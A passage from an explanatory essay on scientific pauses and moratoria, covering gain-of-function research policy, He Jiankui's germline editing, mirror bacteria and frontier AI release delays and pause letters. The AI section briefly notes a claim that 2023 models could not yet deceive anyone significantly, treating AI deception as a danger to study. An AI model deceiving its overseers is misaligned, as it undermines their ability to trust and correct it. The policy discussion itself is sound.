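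Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, said when the pause ended that he was "not persuaded" the potential benefit outweighed the potential harm. In *Headwinds and harm* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic, asks defenders of dangerous gain-of-function research for a single example that has helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. But he supports research on dangerous natural viruses, and points out that when the Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, scientists could reassure the public because they had already studied how it passes between people.

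The disagreement depends partly on what officials would do with the results. A list of worrying mutations helps only if somebody finds a strain carrying them in time and acts on the finding, and the same mutation may have a different effect in another strain. Supporters can answer that an imperfect warning is better than none, and that early warning is a benefit even if it never leads directly to a drug. But Wain-Hobson's question is fair, because the possible harm falls on people everywhere and defenders have had since 2011 to find an example.

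Safer methods may provide some of the same knowledge. In 2014 the government said that reviewers must compare gain-of-function experiments with "potentially safer approaches". This makes the supporters' case harder, because they need to show that the risky experiment's results are useful and also that they add enough to what the alternatives can provide.

### From review to prohibition, 2024 to 2026

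The Covid-19 pandemic increased concern about this research. Some people suspected that scientists had engineered the virus, while others thought the evidence pointed to infected animals as the source. In May 2024 the US government published a single policy to replace the main rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017, according to NIH. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that the new policy "vastly expands" the number of germs, toxins and experiments that need review.

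The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement within 120 days. The order also directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend funding for such research elsewhere until the new policy was in place.

NIH paused 40 projects under the order, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report from *Science*. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Some others studied antibodies without using a pathogen directly. The order therefore stopped work quite different from the experiments that alarmed people in 2011.

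The replacement policy came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. If a project only has the potential to produce such an outcome, an independent body must review it first. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

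In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called this the first explicit prohibition on such research. He has also argued that funding agencies will no longer evaluate their own work. The prohibition has no set condition for ending, although the government must review the policy at least every four years. It is therefore closer to what Maas calls restraint than to a delay. It still covers only federally funded research, and a ban on privately funded experiments would need a new law.

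The 2017 reviewers had to ask whether a project's benefits justified its risks. The new body must mainly decide whether a project belongs to the prohibited class, but a footnote also calls for weighing the benefits for vaccines and treatments. How strict the ban is will depend on how the reviewers interpret that footnote. Lipsitch, who favours tighter control, told Reardon (2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*) that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, objected that researchers cannot always predict an experiment's results, which is why they do the experiment.

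The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the prohibition would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

### Agreement on a procedure

Neither the year-long moratorium nor the three-year pause produced a consensus on safety. Fouchier and his critics still disagreed afterward about both the danger and the benefits. The 2014 pause ended because HHS had adopted a procedure for making decisions, which was the condition set for ending it.

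The scientists at Asilomar had also resumed work without agreeing on the risk, but later experiments, done under containment, reduced the disagreement. Flu researchers have no equivalent test, because they cannot safely measure how an altered virus spreads among people. Better records of laboratory accidents would partly close the gap between Fouchier's estimate and that of Lipsitch and Inglesby, but would not show whether the research helps to prevent pandemics.

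Review can still be useful when experts disagree, because reviewers can refuse the worst proposals and require precautions for others. But its results depend heavily on who appoints the reviewers and how they define the danger. Between 2017 and 2026 the American government went from funding some of this research after review to prohibiting much of it, although nobody had settled how likely an accident was to start a pandemic.

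The suspension that began in 2025 has an exit condition similar to that of the 2014 pause. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that it will end once agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body, steps due in October and November 2026. In early October the 40 projects were apparently still on hold. Reviewers will be able to consider them once the condition is met, but the suspension can end without anyone having found out how dangerous the projects are.

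## Heritable human genome editing: a norm that one scientist broke

Heritable human genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm cell or an early embryo, so that the resulting child can pass the change on to descendants. Most medical gene editing is somatic. It alters cells such as those of the blood or liver, so the patient's children should not inherit any mistake in the DNA. Casgevy, a sickle cell treatment that the FDA approved in 2023, works this way.

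Researchers usually edit with CRISPR, a tool that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts it. CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place. When used on an embryo, it may also leave the child with a mixture of edited and unedited cells, which biologists call mosaicism.

The American government had stopped flu experiments by withholding money, but no single funder controlled embryo editing. Many countries prohibited it, some in vague terms. Scientists therefore relied heavily on a shared norm that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

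### The two conditions of 2015

In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a three-day summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had helped organize Asilomar, chaired the organizing committee, and Paul Berg was a member. The committee's statement, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called any clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible until researchers had resolved the relevant questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

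Laboratory work on embryos could continue as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy. A UNESCO bioethics committee had recommended a moratorium that year. The committee behind the statement did not use that word, but in practice it asked for much the same thing.

Experiments can address the safety condition, but it is much harder to tell whether a broad societal consensus exists. The statement does not specify whose society counts, how much agreement is enough or who would declare that consensus had been reached. It says that all nations share the human genome, but also that each nation has the authority to regulate what happens within its borders. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* points out that the organizers had not designed the summit to produce a consensus even among its attendees.

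A vote in a national legislature after a long public debate would be one workable test of consensus. But it would show only majority support for going ahead, which is less than a consensus, and it would bind only one country. If consensus means that hardly anyone objects, a determined minority could keep the condition from ever being met, and the delay would become permanent.

Later documents set conditions that were easier to meet than the one set in 2015. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, and it asked for broad public participation. In 2018 Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics wanted an opportunity for inclusive debate before Parliament changed the law. Organizers can hold a debate and show that they have done so, whatever the public concludes.

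### He Jiankui's experiment

In January 2017 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, China, told a small meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before resolving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior" (Cohen, 2019, *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*). Five weeks later he asked a hospital ethics committee for approval to create gene-edited people.

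He Jiankui recruited eight couples in which the husband had HIV. He planned to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter immune cells. The fertility procedure included washing the virus out of the sperm, so the embryos were not at risk of infection from their fathers. The edit could only protect the children against infection later in life, which they could avoid in other ways, and it exposed them to all the risks of an untested procedure.

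On 26 November 2018, Chinese time, a reporter revealed the project after finding it in a trial registry, and He Jiankui confirmed that twin girls had been born in October. Two days later he presented his data at the second international summit, in Hong Kong, and disclosed that another woman was pregnant with an edited embryo. One twin still had a working copy of the gene, so she would not be protected even if the theory was right. *We need to know what happened to CRISPR twins Lulu and Nana* (2019), an opinion article in MIT Technology Review, argued that his unpublished paper showed an editing attempt that had gone wrong.

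The evening before the summit, the bioethicist Alta Charo asked He Jiankui about the principles in the 2017 and 2018 reports. He answered that he had "complied with all the criteria". Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian and critic of Asilomar's legacy, argues that scientific leaders had failed to set a clear enough limit. Richard Hynes, who helped write the 2017 report, told Cohen that it gave He Jiankui no licence at all.

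Hynes is right about the report's text. Its criteria were meant for trials to prevent severe inherited disorders, and susceptibility to HIV is not one. But nobody outside the project had the job of checking whether an experiment met the criteria, so He Jiankui could decide for himself whether his did. The hospital later said that its ethics committee had never met to consider the project and that the signatures on the approval were probably forged.

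China ordered the team to stop work on 29 November 2018, and the university later dismissed He Jiankui. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. The court convicted all three of illegal medical practice because none of them had a doctor's licence.

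### The people who knew

He Jiankui's publicist, Ryan Ferrell, listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening before the news broke. Some had objected. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, wrote that the edit met no real medical need and that he would rather not be kept informed. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician who had helped write the 2017 report, spent more than half an hour in January 2018 explaining why the plan was wrong, and assumed that he had talked He out of it.

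Others were more encouraging. Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford, says he advised against the experiment, but when he heard of the pregnancy in April 2018, he replied that it was "quite an achievement". Michael Deem, who supervised He's doctorate at Rice University, was in the room when two couples discussed the consent forms. Deem's lawyers say he did not meet the parents of the edited children. Two unnamed sources told Cohen that He had also informed Pei Duanqing, a member of the 2015 summit committee, and that Pei strongly criticized him. Pei declined to comment.

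The law professor Henry Greely writes in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (2019) that none of the academics who knew warned anyone who might have intervened. Kofler reports in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (2019) that some defended their silence by saying they had been unsure what He intended. Porteus said he had thought about telling someone but did not know where to go. His excuse is fair, because a professor in California had no obvious way to report a colleague in Shenzhen.

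A warning in January 2018, three months before He Jiankui told his confidants of the pregnancy, might have come in time. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposed an international body to receive such warnings. The body would have to separate real warnings from rivals' complaints, and someone in the country concerned would still need the power to act on the real ones.

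### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every scientist had been honest and well-meaning, the unilateralist's curse would have made the norm fragile. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the step's overall effect and goes ahead if it seems good. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the step happens if even one member's estimate is high enough.

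Suppose the step would in fact do harm, and each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If five people each have a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41 per cent. It rises to 65 per cent with ten people and 88 per cent with twenty. To keep it below 5 per cent with twenty people, each would have to be wrong less than about once in 390 times.

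People who read the same reports and attend the same meetings tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these figures. If all five always judged alike, the chance would be 10 per cent. But if their judgments ever differ, the group's risk still grows as more people become able to act.

He Jiankui's case fits this model only partly. He was probably among the most optimistic of the many scientists who could have tried the experiment, but he also had much to gain. In 2017 he asked a business contact to find investors for a company offering "genetic medical tourism", and in 2018 he discussed opening a clinic with a fertility doctor from New York. He had also heard objections from people he respected, so he did not act out of ignorance of other people's views.

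Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. Such people can share their evidence, defer to a law or a vote, or take everyone else's inaction as a sign that they are too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues cite the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA as a successful case of deferring to a group decision.

One objection is that mavericks have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers would presumably have opposed the leak. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. This reply seems stronger for heritable editing than for a leak, because the first people harmed by a mistake would be children who had no say in it.

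The curse also works in reverse if any one member can block a step. Suppose five countries each had a veto over a safe and useful treatment, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly using it. At least one would block the treatment about 41 per cent of the time. A very strict reading of "broad societal consensus" would make this problem much worse by giving a veto to many more parties.

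### A moratorium or a pathway

The organizers of the 2018 summit condemned He Jiankui's experiment but said in the same statement that it was time to define a "translational pathway" toward clinical trials. Greely noticed that they no longer asked for a societal consensus, and thought a reader could easily conclude that the public would be allowed to comment and scientists would decide.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists responded by calling for a global moratorium (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*). They included the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, as well as Berg, who had written his letter on recombinant DNA 45 years earlier. The group wanted countries to pledge voluntarily to allow no clinical use for a fixed period. They thought five years might be appropriate, according to MIT Technology Review's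 *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had a broad consensus among its own people.

This proposal specified whose consensus mattered, but not how to measure it. It also made governments responsible for the decision, so an individual scientist could no longer claim to have met the conditions.

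Critics doubted that a new moratorium would add anything. Greely argued that the 2015 statement already amounted to one, and that the work was illegal in the United States, Britain, most of Europe and apparently China. He called the new demand partly "political theater", although he agreed that public acceptance should be a condition. Charo asked whether anyone could believe that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui.

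A moratorium probably would not have stopped him, since he was already working in secret against a norm he had publicly endorsed. But detailed standards would not have stopped him either. The objection is a reason not to rely on any statement that nobody enforces, so it doesn't favor standards over a moratorium.

The better argument for a pathway is that somebody has to specify what evidence would be enough. Otherwise, a five-year moratorium could end with the safety question no clearer than before. In their *Statement on call for moratorium*, the US National Academies announced an international commission, led jointly with Britain's Royal Society, to write criteria for judging proposed trials. Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory helped turn CRISPR into an editing tool, supported this work and did not sign the call, according to Stammzellen.NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing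 Published* (2019).

The two proposals were compatible, because the commission could have written its criteria during a moratorium. The main disagreement was over what should happen by default. People who wanted a pathway expected trials to follow once the science was good enough, whereas Lander and colleagues allowed that the world might decide never to use the technique.

In *Germline genome editing* (2021), Kaan, Xafis and colleagues thought neither a moratorium nor conventional law was likely to work. They preferred an "informed adaptive consensus", which people working in the field would develop together and revise as they learned more. He Jiankui's case raises a doubt about this idea, because most of the confidants whose reactions Cohen describes knew the existing consensus and thought he was wrong, but did not stop him.

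### The ten-year call and the start-ups

On 27 May 2025, three organizations representing the developers of gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. The ISCT (2025), one of the three, cited the lack of evidence that the technique is safe, the small number of cases that need it while other treatments are improving, and the lack of a global ethical consensus. The organizations know the technology well, but they have an interest in the outcome, because their members develop somatic treatments and a disaster with edited babies could damage the whole field.

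They repeated the call that November, after news reports about companies that wanted to edit embryos. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) calls for the moratorium to last at least ten years and also until robust ethical and legal frameworks exist, so it is unclear whether time alone could end it.

By then several American start-ups had appeared. Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026) reports that Preventive, in California, had raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Another, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. One founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York.

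Origin's scientists take stem cells from donated embryos and test which editing tools correct a harmful mutation, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The company has not tried to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which would be illegal in the United States. Tie hopes to gather enough evidence of safety to persuade Congress to lift its ban on the FDA considering trials with edited embryos.

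One couple donated embryos and also invested in the company. The wife carries a mutation that causes growths in the bowel and often cancer, and each of their embryos has about an even chance of inheriting it. Most couples like them can have a clinic test their embryos and choose an unaffected one, so critics see little need for editing. This couple found only one healthy embryo after several rounds of treatment, and the pregnancy ended in miscarriage. Editing might give such couples more embryos to use, though it would not prevent a miscarriage.

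Newer tools are more precise than the one He Jiankui used. Base editing, for instance, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. But a June 2026 headline in *Chemical & Engineering News*, which ISCT reproduces, reads "Base editing in human embryos fixes some mutations and creates others".

Laboratory work can measure such errors and how often an edit misses some of the cells, but not how an edited child will develop over a lifetime or how the change will affect later generations. Unlike a drug trial, the first trial of heritable editing would have to create the people who bear the risk, and stopping the trial would not undo an edit that went wrong.

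Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who served on the 2015 committee, fears that Origin is moving too fast and that a mistake would set back the whole field. Tie says that safety comes first and that she has independent oversight. Charo worries about "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics offer the procedure in countries with looser rules. A company would then need only one government to allow the procedure, whatever Congress decided.

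## Mirror bacteria: stopping before the thing can be built

He Jiankui could break the norm against heritable editing because the tools for it already existed. Nobody could yet make mirror bacteria when 38 scientists warned, in December 2024, that the organisms might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across the world (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). The scientists argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria "unless compelling evidence emerges" that the dangers would not be extraordinary. Several of them had once hoped to build mirror cells themselves.

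### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, as a left hand mirrors a right. Chemists call this property chirality. Living things mostly use one form of each. Their DNA and RNA contain right-handed building blocks, and their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids.

Handedness matters because molecules in the body work by fitting together. "My left glove won't fit my right hand," Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but cannot get energy from it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

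A mirror bacterium would be a cell in which all these molecules had the opposite handedness. On its own, it would work as well as the ordinary bacterium it copied. Evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium would have to be made in a laboratory.

Adamala and colleagues thought mirror bacteria were "at least a decade away". Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that it might take 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years and quotes another of the 38 co-authors, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak: "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" James Smith, also one of the 38, told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion.

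### Why the usual defences might fail

The immune system recognizes bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so Adamala and colleagues expected it to recognize mirror bacteria poorly and make few antibodies against them. Bacteria get through the skin, gut and lungs all the time, and a healthy person's immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. They might not need the adaptations that other germs use against a particular host, so one strain could infect many species.

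Outside the body, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Many of the microscopic predators that eat bacteria might leave them alone, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not work on them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species, and people, animals and crops would be exposed to them repeatedly.

Drugs might protect some patients, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. The technical report that accompanied the *Science* article considers releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria and finds "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms" (quoted by Hanks in The Debrief).

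At Asilomar, scientists had ended a moratorium by agreeing to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues opposed creating mirror bacteria even with such built-in safeguards. A bacterium that depends on a nutrient absent from nature might evolve to live without it, or someone might make a mistake. Even if the safeguard held, another laboratory could copy the method and leave the safeguard out.

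### Evidence about parts, inference about the whole

Some steps in the argument rest on experiments. Immune cells normally cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces, but mirror proteins resist being cut. They also do not reliably provoke antibodies. Many ordinary bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, which suggests that mirror versions could find food in nature.

The claim about viruses is a strong inference, because a virus has to use its host's molecular machinery to reproduce. Adamala and colleagues were less certain about predators and antibiotics, writing that mirror bacteria "may" resist them. The largest inference is from how separate molecules behave to how a living cell would behave. Nobody has tested how a mirror bacterium would grow in a body, or whether it could compete with ordinary microbes, which can use much more of the food around them.

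Reversed handedness might also make the bacterium less harmful. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) summarizes a roundtable that Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired in January 2025. The participants thought a mirror bacterium might be unable to do some of the things that make ordinary germs dangerous, such as invading cells, but they did not know how far this would offset its ability to evade the immune system. They also thought some current antibiotics could treat an infection, contrary to popular accounts in which no medicine would work. Antibiotics would do little to protect wildlife, however.

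In a letter to *Science* in February 2025, Ratmir Derda and colleagues called for more attention to glycans, the sugar chains on cell surfaces. If immune systems can recognize mirror glycans, one of the main steps in the argument against building mirror bacteria is weaker than it looked.

Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* calls the technical report's language "painstakingly speculative". Michael Kay, a biochemist and one of the 38, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that too little was known to put a firm figure on the risk. Nobody can therefore calculate an expected loss, but a hypothetical example shows what the benefits would have to outweigh. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing a tenth of humanity amounts to more than 8,000 expected deaths.

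The main proposed benefit of mirror bacteria is cheaper manufacturing of mirror molecules for drugs. Adamala and colleagues replied that there are other ways to make those molecules. The British roundtable was less sure, noting that chemists cannot yet make some of the most promising ones in large quantities. That is still a reason to look for better chemistry before considering a new organism. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) applied a framework they had developed for gain-of-function experiments and concluded that the risks of mirror organisms "currently far outweigh the benefits".

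### The researchers who changed their minds

The idea that mirror organisms might be dangerous predates 2024. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, scientists warned in *Science* in 1992 that such organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. But the warning did not deter researchers. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the enthusiasm of George Church, a Harvard geneticist, and the writer Ed Regis in their book *Regenesis*, where they suggested that mirror life would be naturally contained because it would not interact with other living things.

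In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", as Asimov Press describes. Adamala was one of the four scientists leading it, according to an opinion column in Mint. BBC Science Focus reports that the European Union and China had also funded mirror-life projects.

Adamala and Kay had hoped to help create mirror life, but both signed the 2024 warning. So did Church, along with Craig Venter and John Glass, who had spent decades on synthetic life. Most of the 38 signers had initially doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, until their own analysis changed their minds. They came to see the isolation that Church and Regis found reassuring as a danger, because if an organism does not interact with other life, nothing can eat it or fight it off.

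The warning is more credible because people with a stake in the research gave it up, though that does not prove them right. They also gave up less than Paul Berg did in 1971, when he postponed an experiment his laboratory was nearly ready to do. Mirror cells were still a distant goal, and there was no product to sell.

BBC Science Focus knew of no group still trying to create mirror organisms. The Mint column says that the "moratorium has held" and lists five conditions that made this possible, including the absence of commercial money. But the moratorium has not yet had a real test, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by 2026 even if everyone had ignored the warning.

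### Paris, Manchester and Singapore

Some of the 38 formed the advisory committee of a new nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Smith directs. It organized a series of meetings. At the first, held at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June 2025, most participants agreed that nobody should create mirror life. A technical workshop followed in Manchester that September. KZ24 News, a Russian-language site, reports that the National University of Singapore hosted an international conference on 28 September 2026.

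At the 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting, the statement on mirror life received 96 signatures, about three times the number needed for publication. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium that year. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists further statements, including one from Germany's biological safety commission in September 2025.

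In February 2026 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the US-based Nuclear Threat Initiative jointly called for national and international rules. A month later the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". It proposed a global forum to agree on "red lines".

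None of these statements is binding. Funders have more direct power over the work. Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’* reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has refused to support efforts to create mirror organisms, and Renaissance Philanthropy announced a similar policy in November 2025. Like the American funding pause of 2014, these refusals do not stop anyone who has other funding. Glass has called for laws that would stop them.

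Inspectors would also need a way to recognize a mirror organism, because current disease surveillance cannot. MacKenzie and colleagues propose using dyes that attach to DNA and give off light that twists one way or the other depending on the DNA's handedness. They have not yet built a working test, but they could safely try one on Z-DNA, a left-handed form that occurs in ordinary cells.

### Where to draw the line

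Almost everyone in the debate wants work on mirror molecules to continue. The body's enzymes do not easily break them down, so drugs based on them can last longer. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*, mention one such drug, NOX-A12, that researchers are testing against leukaemia and a type of brain cancer.

The disagreement is about the steps between a mirror molecule and a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues would prohibit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They also suggest monitoring purchases of some ingredients. They want no new restrictions on mirror drugs and think most research on synthetic cells of normal handedness should continue.

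Participants in the British roundtable suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA that laboratories may make, since drugs need only short pieces. But they noted that mirror DNA could also store data durably, and that rules on long sequences would affect that research.

The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, so a mirror version might produce useful mirror proteins but would also bring a mirror cell closer. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop in Washington in September 2025, requested by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. One speaker, Andrew Ellington, said that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Joel Schneider pointed out that large technical hurdles might remain even after someone had made one.

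Ting Zhu, whose laboratory has worked on a mirror ribosome for almost ten years, wrote in *Nature* in 2025 that the laboratory was still years from succeeding. He considers a whole mirror organism far beyond present-day science, and wants regulators to distinguish mirror molecules from mirror organisms.

Other critics think there is too little evidence to support detailed rules. At the Washington workshop, Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and Romy Chakraborty said it was premature to identify ways to reduce the risk. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticizes the discussion for concentrating on the dangers, and argues that mirror bacteria also offer opportunities.

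These objections are stronger against some restrictions than others. A rule against building a whole mirror bacterium does very little harm now, because nobody can build one and no patients or companies depend on one. Collingridge thought a technology was easy to control at this early stage, but that little was known about its effects. Restricting work on mirror ribosomes or long mirror DNA could delay useful research, so it needs better evidence that such work brings researchers close to building a mirror cell.

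The argument for restricting the earlier steps anyway comes from the unilateralist's curse. If many laboratories could make a mirror bacterium, the one most optimistic about its safety could decide for everyone by making it. No laboratory can do so today, and keeping the intermediate steps difficult limits how many will ever be able to.

### What evidence could lift the stop

The British roundtable concluded that "we won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". If so, the best test of whether mirror bacteria are safe would require creating them, which the stop is meant to prevent.

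Safer experiments could settle part of the question. Speakers in Washington suggested exposing animals or lab-grown tissue to mirror components that both sides agreed on, and measuring how quickly and strongly the immune system reacts. They also wanted to know whether natural predators would eat mirror organisms. Adamala and colleagues support research on how mirror molecules affect the immune system, provided nobody makes a mirror bacterium or its key precursors.

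Such tests could more easily strengthen the case for the stop than justify lifting it. If several kinds of animal failed to react to mirror components, the main fear would look well founded. A strong reaction in mice would be reassuring about mice and probably people, but the warning also covers insects, plants and whole ecosystems. The *Science* article does not say who would decide how many species are enough.

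Reviewers in earlier cases could get around this problem. Rowe and Martin could feed engineered bacteria to mice in a sealed laboratory because they knew how to contain the virus they were testing. The collider physicists could point to billions of years of cosmic rays. Mirror life has no comparable natural record. Speakers in Washington asked whether mirror organisms, or traces of them, might exist somewhere in nature. Finding that they had once lived and died out would be reassuring, but finding nothing would not be, since they may never have arisen.

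The condition Adamala and colleagues set may therefore be impossible to meet in practice, which would turn the stop into what Maas calls restraint. Adamala and colleagues seem prepared for that, since they see little to lose by never building the organism. The Chinese and American organizations left out the condition and said such organisms "should never be created".

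## Frontier AI: staged release, calls for a pause, and the pauses of 2026

Hardly anyone would lose anything yet by giving up mirror bacteria, because no company sells them. AI companies, by contrast, have models on the market, newer ones in training and investors waiting for returns. Several have delayed a release since 2019, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, also stopped or postponed training. In each case, the company held back only its own work. Outsiders have called for every developer to stop, so far without success.

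### GPT-2, released in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly small laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that had learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and could therefore write. OpenAI at first published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

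Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained the reasoning behind staged release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Each stage gave researchers time to look for misuse of a smaller model and others time to prepare for a larger one. OpenAI's condition for releasing the full model was loose, and when it released that model it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

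Staged release has two weaknesses. The fact that a small model has caused no harm is limited evidence about a bigger one that can do more, and OpenAI could delay only its own copy. In August 2019 two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full model, which they estimated had cost about $50,000 in computing. A determined person could therefore already download a replica while OpenAI was still withholding the full model in its last stage.

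Companies still stage their releases. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of its lead by doing so. Replicating a frontier model now costs far more than $50,000, so a delay gives more time than it did in 2019, but only until a rival catches up.

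### The letters of 2023 and 2025

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, co-wrote the paper on doomsday catastrophes and colliders. The signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. A footnote gave examples of technologies that society had already paused, such as heritable human gene editing and gain-of-function research.

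The signers wanted laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They did not say what should happen if the six months ended before anyone had met that standard.

No major laboratory announced a pause. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter lacked technical detail about where to stop, though he said OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but it contained no call to stop any work. In November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, where several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release.

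Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had little to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about those dangers. But the signers had also wanted time to write rules and set up audits, which did not require more capable models.

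The institute's second call, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, sought a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, to the political strategist Steve Bannon, and their number later passed 100,000.

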